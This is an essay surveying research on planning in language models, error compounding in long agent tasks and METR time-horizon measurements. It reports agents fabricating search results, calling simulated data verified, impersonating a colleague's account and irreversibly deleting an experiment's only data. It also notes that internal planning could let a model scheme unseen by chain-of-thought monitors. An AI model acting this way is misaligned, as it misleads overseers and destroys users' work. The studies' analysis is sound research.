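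Studies of smaller models have mostly not found planning. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four open models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing all the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Strengthening the features for a particular word there made the models write that word immediately in 703 of 720 samples, and did not change the rhyme. Jacopin thinks these results limit where Anthropic's finding applies but don't refute it, because the models are much smaller than Haiku and Jacopin used a different method to find features. Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, also found that Gemma 2 2B improvises on the poem task where Haiku planned. When it writes code, it sometimes plans and sometimes improvises, even on similar problems.

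Planning one word ahead seems easier. Hanna and Ameisen gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always chose "a". When the researchers switched off the features for the planned word, the models did worse on "an". When they made those features five times stronger in cases a model had got wrong, the model did much better.

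The smaller models sometimes identified the later word but still failed to fit the earlier one to it. For example, they could calculate that one dog was left and yet write "there are 1 dog". This resembles the failure on the star graph, where models also have difficulty making an earlier choice depend on something later. Even the larger Qwen models seldom planned far ahead when they wrote couplets.

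### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

A planned rhyme is only one word, and networks that play games provide better evidence of plans with several steps. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. The full engine searches through possible continuations, but they used only the network that suggests a move after a single pass over the board. They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. Each had a winning sequence of at least three moves, starting with the network's move, the opponent's reply and the network's next move.

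They changed each board slightly so that the best move was different, then ran the network on the original board while copying in its activity from the changed board, one square at a time. Copying the activity for the square where the third move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average by enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Copying the activity for the most influential square with no obvious role in the puzzle would, on average, have taken it down only to about 37%. Setting one number to zero cut a link that carried information from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this alone lowered the odds by enough to take a probability of 50% down to 18% or lower.

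Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where the network was especially likely to look ahead, and they do not claim that it does so in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, but that this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead, so a network that can look ahead may still play a different move from the one its look-ahead supports.

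In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The network had learned by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure. For each square, a probe could predict from the network's internal activations whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together these predictions usually traced whole routes from the boxes to their targets.

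The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. They changed its internal activity to mark squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and to point it towards the start of the long route. When they changed the plan for the network's own path, it took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on which layer they altered. For the path of a box, the figure was 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size succeeded at most about a third of the time.

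The network's plans also improved when it had longer to compute. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five steps of a level, the plan that the probe read became steadily more accurate. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that a network of the same type sometimes delays an irreversible move while it refines its plan. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), giving such a network extra time at the start raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%.

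The chess network and the Sokoban networks show that a network can contain plans of several steps. But none of them learned from text, so they don't show that predicting the next word would produce such plans.

### How much planning fits without written steps

The Sokoban network can go over the same board repeatedly before it moves. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of successive operations per token. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. The chess results show that a network with a fixed number of layers can still look ahead to some extent, but a long enough plan will need more successive steps than the layers provide.

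A chain of thought supplies the intermediate steps. Each token the model writes starts another pass through the network, which can use everything written so far. On the star graph, a model could write 61, 20, 88 before giving its answer, and each of those tokens would take a single lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical work showing that next-token prediction can learn some otherwise unlearnable multi-step tasks when the training examples include each step before the answer. Their own examples contained no such steps. Training that rewards outcomes may also teach a model these steps, since the model then works from its own text.

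Researchers have demonstrated only small internal plans in language models. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the planned rhyme was on average eight tokens away, and in the "a" or "an" task, the planned word came right after the article. None of these experiments showed a language model holding a series of subgoals internally. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, the models that solved planning problems with hundreds of steps wrote long chains of thought first. On this evidence, current language models can choose a nearby target without writing anything down, but they probably need written steps for most long-term plans.

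The real limit could be higher, because the experiments on open models tested none with more than 70 billion parameters and the methods can miss plans that are present. The limit also matters for oversight, since Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model able to plan internally could scheme without alerting monitors. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought would be of little use against a plan that never appears there.

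## Why do agents fail more often as tasks get longer?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, and agents often fail to correct their mistakes. Even a small, constant error rate therefore makes long tasks much harder than short ones. In some recent tests, success fell faster than a constant error rate would predict, partly because earlier errors made later ones more likely. Models also make mistakes when carrying out a plan someone else gave them, which limits how much a good plan helps.

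### The compounding-error model

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes an *n*-step task with probability *p*^*n*. The same rule applied to SokoBench's corridors, but there *p* was the chance of a slip.

The 50% length is the number of steps *n* at which *p*^*n* = 0.5, so *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. Raising the per-step success rate *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 increases this length from 69 steps to 693, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the manageable task ten times longer. When *p* is close to 1, *n* is roughly 0.69 / (1 − *p*), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

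Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same formula and use it to argue that short-task tests can hide progress. When a model's single-step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5%, its 50% length doubles from 69 steps to 138, even though the gain looks tiny on a single-step test.

Repairing mistakes has the same effect as avoiding them. Suppose 1 step in 100 goes wrong, but the agent catches and fixes nine in ten of these errors before they do any harm. Then only 1 step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, so the 50% length is again 693 steps. This assumes that the checks introduce no new errors and that the agent can undo its mistakes.

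Higher reliability requires shorter tasks. The 80% length, meaning the number of steps at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, is ln 0.8 / ln *p*, where *p* is the chance of success at each step. Its ratio to the 50% length is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, whatever the value of *p*. An agent with a 50% length of 69 steps therefore has an 80% length of 22. Researchers can compare this ratio with measured time horizons.

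All the assumptions behind this model are doubtful. The error rate may rise as a run goes on, errors may come in clusters, and agents sometimes recover. Steps also differ in difficulty, so one hard decision can affect the outcome more than a hundred routine actions.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else wrote

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a model that fails has failed at execution. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The plan was the sequence of words the model received, one per turn. The model looked up each word's number and added it to a running total. If the first two words stood for 12 and −30, the correct totals were 12 and then −18.

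The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without a chain of thought. All except the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best, Qwen3-32B, fewer than half of the runs were still error-free after 15 turns. In the simple model, that corresponds to an accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn, clearly lower than on the first turn.

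Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones that were just as good at a single step. The task requires no knowledge or planning, so the larger models could not have gained their advantage from either. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger networks may contain redundant circuits whose errors cancel out. However, a majority vote over many answers from a smaller model helped only slightly.

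Accuracy also fell as the turns went by. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even if its starting total was wrong, so the decline was not just an early mistake carried forward. It could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the errors in it. To separate the two, they rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

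Even when the record was entirely correct, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone hurt their performance. Models with more than 200 billion parameters hardly had this problem. But even the largest models did worse as the share of wrong answers in the record rose, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Because the researchers controlled how many answers were wrong, this is good evidence that errors in a model's context cause further errors. One plausible reason is that next-token training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely.

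Models that think before they answer did not show this weakness. With thinking on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for correct answers rather than likely ones. Their earlier reasoning is also absent from their context, so they work out each turn more independently.

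Gemma 3 12B, which did not think before answering, also lasted longer when its context held only the most recent turns. Dropping older turns works for a running total because the latest total contains everything the model needs from them, but an agent repairing a large program may need something it read two hours earlier. Telling models to check their earlier answers helped less. The Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of context window, and the Qwen models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

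Thinking also lets a model do far more in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to add up the values assigned to many words at once, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers without a chain of thought. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176, each with at least 80% accuracy. In the simple model, where every step has the same chance of error, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, so the best current ones may well do better.

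Adding numbers is much easier than most work, and success at it does not guarantee success at other tasks. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three more realistic agent tests, and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled it. They based this estimate on descriptions of agents repeating earlier mistakes, which would also fit an agent that repeats itself because it can't find a better approach.

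### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using one spare peg and never placing a disk on a smaller one. A short rule solves the puzzle, which is to move everything except the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the rest on top of it. The rule is hierarchical because moving the smaller disks is the same problem with one disk fewer. But the shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

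In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) reported that reasoning models solved small versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle but failed completely on large ones, even when given the algorithm. They took this as evidence of a basic limit on such models' reasoning.

The compounding-error model predicts a collapse like this even for an AI model that understands the puzzle perfectly. If it gets 99.9% of its moves right, it solves the puzzle with 7 disks (127 moves) 88% of the time, with 10 disks (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and with 12 disks (4,095 moves) 2% of the time. A graph of success against the number of disks would seem to show a sudden failure of understanding, even though the chance of an error on each move stayed the same.

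Sinha and colleagues interpret Apple's result this way, arguing that the models had the right plan because they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. Their own experiment shows that models can fail on long tasks that require no reasoning, but it does not prove that the same thing happened in Apple's tests. Giving the models the algorithm did not help, which also fits their view, because instructions add little when a model already has the plan.

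Part of the disagreement is about what counts as reasoning. A person who knows the puzzle's rule would probably also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves, but would likely notice the illegal position and go back. A model that neither follows a rule reliably nor notices when it breaks the rule lacks something important, whether or not we call it reasoning.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) objected in a comment on the paper that the collapse reflected the conditions of the test, including the lack of tools. A model that can write and run a few lines of code can solve the puzzle for any number of disks without writing out thousands of moves. The largest versions also exceed the space available for an answer. Sixteen disks take 65,535 moves, and even at one token per move, that would take all but one of the 65,536 tokens that Gemini 3.1 Pro had in Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests.

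Later results support the critics. In those planning tests, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps, which is longer than the solution for ten disks. Apple's experiment is good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out very long procedures, but weak evidence that they could not plan.

### Four studies of real runs

Real tasks are messier than sums and puzzles, because an agent also has to interpret error messages, find the right button and decide what to do next. Four studies from 2026 tried to locate the mistakes in such work:

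- Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined runs on software, terminal and biology tasks.
- Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, made tasks gradually longer in a set of tests called HORIZON.
- Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed failed runs by teams of agents.
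- Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave web agents plans based on the work of human experts.

All four studies used language models for some of the labelling. Several report *kappa*, a measure of agreement between two judges, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Study | Sample | Who labelled the runs | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
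| Rahman and colleagues | 2,518 runs | People found the first mistakes; Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash classified the mistakes | Kappa of 0.73 between people on the first mistake, and 0.66 between the models on its broad type |
| Wang, Bai and colleagues | More than 3,100 runs | A language model | On 40 failed runs each, kappa of 0.61 between two people and 0.84 between a person and the model |
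| Wang, Wen and colleagues | 95 failed runs | Claude | Within one step of existing human labels in 59% of 88 runs |
| Aghzal and colleagues | 104 web tasks | GPT-5-nano judged whether each subgoal and task had succeeded | The researchers checked some of the judgements by hand |

Rahman and colleagues' own results are a reason for caution about labels from language models. They asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs, and none named the right step in more than a third of the software or terminal runs. The models were often close, though. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 22% of software runs and came within three steps in 49%. So Claude's labels in Wang, Wen and colleagues' study are probably more reliable for the rough stage where a run went wrong than for the exact step.

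### How quickly success falls

HORIZON covers websites, operating-system commands, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. Wang, Bai and colleagues started with tasks that a model could solve, then lengthened them by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded less often as tasks grew longer in all four domains, and the decline was usually slow at first and then sharp.

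Success fell most steeply on the robot tasks. As they got longer, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and then 7%, and Claude's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. If every added part had been as easy as the shortest task, GPT-5-mini's rate would have fallen to 7% only after about 34 parts. But Wang, Bai and colleagues report that success dropped steeply after even minimal extensions.

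A constant error rate evidently does not explain such a rapid decline, but the longer tasks were probably also harder in other ways. An arm that moves one cube may knock over another it has already stacked. The models also had to write the whole plan before the robot moved, so they could not react. The researchers chose web and operating-system tasks that GPT-5-mini had just solved. It may have solved some by luck, so its success rate would probably have dropped a little on a second attempt even if the tasks had stayed the same length.

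Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but their summary figures are too coarse to confirm this. One group, with 72.5% of the failures, combines planning errors with misunderstood instructions, problems in the environment and accumulated mistakes. The other, with 27.5%, combines limited memory and forgotten constraints with false assumptions.

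### Bad subgoals or bad execution?

Rahman and colleagues classified 6,967 mistakes from software and terminal runs. They counted a decision as a mistake if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from any path to a solution. Mistakes in taking actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, made up 45.1%, and planning mistakes made up 24.0%.

These shares probably overstate the importance of execution, because many bad actions follow from an earlier error. An agent that is wrong about why a test fails may issue a dozen useless commands. The language-model judges also marked each mistake as new or a consequence of an earlier one. Only 35% of the action mistakes were new (about 16% of all mistakes), compared with 69% of the reasoning mistakes. In 46% of the runs that went wrong, the first mistake was a reasoning or planning error.

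Many of these reasoning errors are false beliefs about the situation, and others may be short-sighted choices. Only some are bad subgoals, so fewer than 46% of runs began with one. Counting first mistakes also misses part of the problem, because about 43% of the failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point.

The failures that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied also tended to begin early. According to Claude's labels, the typical fault occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 42% of the runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having enough information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran, and in 11%, an agent misread or ignored an observation. Claude often placed the origin before the step that people had marked as decisive, usually because the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

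Aghzal and colleagues tested more directly how much planning matters. They used 104 tasks on live websites for which experts had marked the essential intermediate states. GPT-5-nano turned these states into short plans, and the researchers corrected the wording by hand. When GPT-5-nano then tried to carry out the plans, it completed every subgoal in 38.5% of cases and succeeded at the task in 36.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 29.2% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 17.3%.

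The plans contained three subgoals on average. A 38.5% chance of completing all three corresponds to about 73% per subgoal, and at that rate an agent would complete ten subgoals 4% of the time. GPT-5-nano often misjudged what was on the page or what its actions would do. About a third of its actions changed nothing, and about a third of its attempts to open a URL directly led to a page that did not exist.

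These models were small and cheap and saw each page only as text, so stronger agents may have much less trouble. Planning may still have mattered, because the human-derived plans worked better than those GPT-5-nano wrote in ordinary English. Its PDDL plans did almost as well as the human-derived ones.

Planning failures are also hard to separate from execution failures. When Aghzal and colleagues let the agents revise their plans once after a failure, success rose substantially, even though the revised plans resembled the human plans less than the original ones had. The agents had learned something about the website from the first attempt. If a plan includes filtering the results by price and the site has no such filter, the agent has failed to execute the step, but someone who knew the site would have written a different plan.

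### Failure to recover

A mistake matters less if the agent corrects it, but most of the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied did not. After a first mistake, they solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake. Agents usually noticed an error only when the environment returned an error message, and caught it unprompted in about one run in seven.

Errors also came in clusters. In software runs, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues produced, but it has other possible causes. A difficult task or a weak model will lead to many errors in the same run even if none causes another. A broken program can also make the next step harder, regardless of what is in the agent's context.

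The error rates after correct steps suggest that recovery matters, because most runs would include at least one mistake. If those rates stayed constant, an agent would get through an average software run of 28 steps without a mistake 43% of the time, and an average terminal run of 33 steps 17% of the time.

Software agents that went wrong overlooked the error in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Terminal agents usually noticed their errors but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because software agents can see from a failing test that something is wrong and from a passing one that the repair worked. This is plausible, but the terminal tasks may also have been harder to recover after an error. The researchers describe these comparisons as directional because the samples are smaller.

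Some mistakes cannot be repaired. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted a directory that held the only copy of a long experiment. The test still counted the task as solved. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three quarters of them irreversible.

In other cases, the agent had the information it needed to correct its mistake but didn't use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, even though two of its observations had shown what was wrong.

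This agent's run was not among the 95 failed runs, but the same pattern was common in them. In 72% of them, according to Claude's labels, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to verify some results noted that the distances to several gyms were "simulated", but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents that did change course tended to change their next action but keep the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned.

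These figures exaggerate how often agents ignore evidence, because the sample contains only failed runs. An agent that noticed the contradiction and corrected itself would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Longer records are also more likely to contain a contradiction, and a reader who already knows that the run failed can see it more easily.

Some long runs fail for reasons largely unrelated to the model's abilities. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the records of 58 runs by one team of agents and found that a content filter had crashed 26 of them. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, human annotators had blamed an agent other than the coordinator, although the coordinator's request had triggered the crash.

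The evidence does not support a single ranking of bad subgoals, bad execution and failure to recover as causes of failure. Faulty reasoning and planning seem to start many failures in software and terminal work, while poor execution can make small web agents fail even when they have a good plan. Recovery matters in both settings. In the simple model, an agent that repairs a share *r* of its errors can complete tasks 1/(1 − *r*) times as long at the same success rate. That is 1.2 times as long if it repairs 19% of them, and 3.6 times if it repairs 72%. The comparison is rough because Rahman and colleagues' recovery rates refer to whole runs, not individual errors, but it suggests that a terminal agent could gain more from recovering as often as the software agents did than from halving its error rate.

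## How long a task can AI systems now complete, and what does that show about planning?

According to press accounts from November 2026, the best models can complete software tasks that would take a person about a working week. In daily research work at OpenAI, agents finish only about half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Neither figure shows how far ahead a model plans, because a week's work often consists of many short pieces that the model can check one at a time.

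### How METR measures a time horizon

The usual measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate. The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may take much more or much less than two hours to complete a two-hour task.

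METR first has people do a set of tasks against the clock, most of them in software. If several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If nobody does, a researcher estimates the time. Each model then attempts each task, usually eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. In a post of March 2026, METR sets out the curve that it fits to the results, which amounts to

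*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is always *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

A few tasks can shift this curve substantially. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task lasting two to four hours. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR excluded the tasks it had made public, the estimate fell to about 7 hours.

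The human times are uncertain too. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those 31. It later calculated that four in five of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours might take five. The estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high on the whole, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

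### The update of November 2026

In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. With the larger set of tasks, METR found that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Some of that acceleration came from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimates for old versions of GPT-4 and raised those for newer models. By the spring of 2026, the horizon had reached about 16 hours with Claude Mythos Preview, and METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do.

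Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. They added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. The week is presumably a 50% horizon, the figure METR normally reports first.

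A doubling every 3.6 months means a tenfold increase each year. The two reported numbers are at least consistent, since GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, and at that pace the frontier would have reached about 44 hours by September 2026. The 2025 paper predicted that in under a decade agents would complete a large fraction of software tasks lasting days or weeks, even if its measurements were wrong by a factor of ten. On METR's own tasks, agents reached week-long work in less than two years.

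Models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They seem to be improving. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, so the press accounts disagree about how close the best models are.

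Designing a test probably calls for more foresight than most programming. A programmer can run the code and see what breaks, but the designer of a test may not learn for weeks that models can pass it by guessing. But a useless design is not clear evidence of bad planning, because the model may have planned the work well and had a poor idea of what METR's researchers wanted to know.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

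The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed treating the 50% horizon as a half-life. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in the time a human would take, its success rate is *p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *t* is the task's length and *h* is the 50% horizon. The success rate halves each time the task grows by *h*. With a two-hour horizon, the agent would complete 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. This is the compounding-error model with minutes in place of steps, so the 80% horizon should again be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

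The ratio matters in practice because few people would rely on a system that fails half the time. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, criticizes METR's headline figures for this reason in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that a graph with a 50% success threshold does not address reliability at all.

The table below compares the two horizons for four of the models that METR has measured. The GPT-5 figures come from METR's report on the model, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Both pairs of figures predate METR's larger set of tasks. The 80% figure for Mythos comes from Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

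| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | just over 1 h | about 0.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | 4 h | about 0.25 |
| Constant failure rate | *h* | 0.32*h* | 0.32 |

All four ratios are below a third. If its failure rate were constant, Claude Opus 4.5 would have completed 80% of tasks lasting 93 minutes, but it reached 80% only on tasks of up to 27 minutes. Taken at face value, the ratios imply that the models fail at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate predicts and complete more of the very long ones.

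A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern. Suppose a model has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant on each task, yet over the whole set its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The pattern could also arise if the failure rate falls during a run, for instance because an agent is less likely to fail once it has set up its tools and found an approach that works.

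Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is probably an artefact of the method, because the fitted curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on tasks that should be trivial. When METR changed a few results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. This raised the 80% horizon from about a tenth of the 50% horizon to more than a fifth.

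METR also tried other reasonable curves. Some lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and some raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Together, changes that large would raise a ratio of 0.1 to 0.3, close to what a half-life predicts. Noise in the human times also lowers the ratio. One alternative, a Weibull survival curve, generalises the half-life by letting the failure rate rise or fall during a task. It predicted results on unseen groups of tasks about as well as METR's usual curve. The low ratios are therefore weak evidence against a constant failure rate.

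The four models' 50% and 80% horizons are somewhat better evidence against a collapse in success beyond some task length. If doubling a task's length made the plan far more than twice as hard to find, the failure rate per unit of length would rise as tasks got longer. Success would then collapse, and the 80% horizon would be more than a third of the 50% horizon. None of the four models has an 80% horizon that long relative to its 50% horizon.

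Wang, Bai and colleagues found that success collapsed when they lengthened the same tasks step by step in HORIZON. Their result and METR's can both be right, because METR's eight-hour tasks are different tasks from its one-hour ones, not longer versions of them. A mixture of easy and hard work could therefore hide a failure rate that rises within each task. METR's long tasks may also need little more planning than its short ones.

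### How agents do on real research work

Two OpenAI reports, *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), give figures on the tasks that the company's researchers assign to agents. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours.

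The kind of work affected success more than its length did. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Success rates also vary across the broader categories in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure. Doubling the length of a task lowered the October success rate only from 46% to 35%, whereas a constant failure rate would have lowered it to 21%.

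The writer Ramez Naam argues from these figures that METR's graph badly overstates what AI can do. He calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. At Google, which published a similar chart for a single period, the figure is about nine minutes. Horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections did.

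Naam calculated those projections from models' scores on a general index of AI capability, using the rule of thumb that five more points double the horizon. The longest measured 80% horizon that he cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Several differences between the two kinds of data could explain much of this large gap.

One possible difference is whose time the figures measure. METR's task lengths are the times taken by generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the company's code, a task that METR would list at three hours might count as 20 minutes. A tenfold difference would reduce Naam's gaps to factors of about three and four.

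METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's data cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI reports that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer work. If the tasks of a given length are also getting harder, success rates will understate the models' progress. But researchers may also hold back tasks they expect an agent to do badly, which would make the agents look better than they are.

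OpenAI's method adds further uncertainty. In the September report, an AI classifier decided whether a task succeeded, the human times were estimates, and the results excluded tasks with unclear outcomes, which were probably the messier ones. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours also needed at least one human intervention.

How fast the horizon grows also depends on the success rate chosen. If METR's formula also describes OpenAI's tasks, the published percentages imply that the 50% horizon rose from roughly 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation from two rounded numbers per month, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. But it may explain how Naam can see slow progress in a period when OpenAI's agents doubled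 their success rate on tasks of two to four hours.

Some of the gap is probably real. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. TechRadar reports that agents at OpenAI still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

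### Why a long task need not require a deep plan

The time a task takes a human measures how much work it contains, not how far ahead anyone has to plan. Suppose a 40-hour job comes already divided into 80 half-hour parts, each with a test that shows whether it works. An agent completes a part 80% of the time, and it can retry a part that fails its test, up to three tries in all. If the tries are independent, it completes each part 99.2% of the time and the whole job 53% of the time. On jobs like this the agent would have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, although it never planned more than half an hour ahead. Without the tests and retries, its chance of finishing would be less than one in 50 million.

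Some of METR's tasks resemble that job. One is to write software that processes payments across time zones and currencies without counting any of them twice. Marcus notes in *The latest AI scaling graph* that people needed 23 hours and 37 minutes for it on average, and that the specification is 3,000 words long. That specification covers what the program must do in many awkward cases. The programmer still has to design the software, but many of the decisions that would make such a project hard to plan in a real company have already been made.

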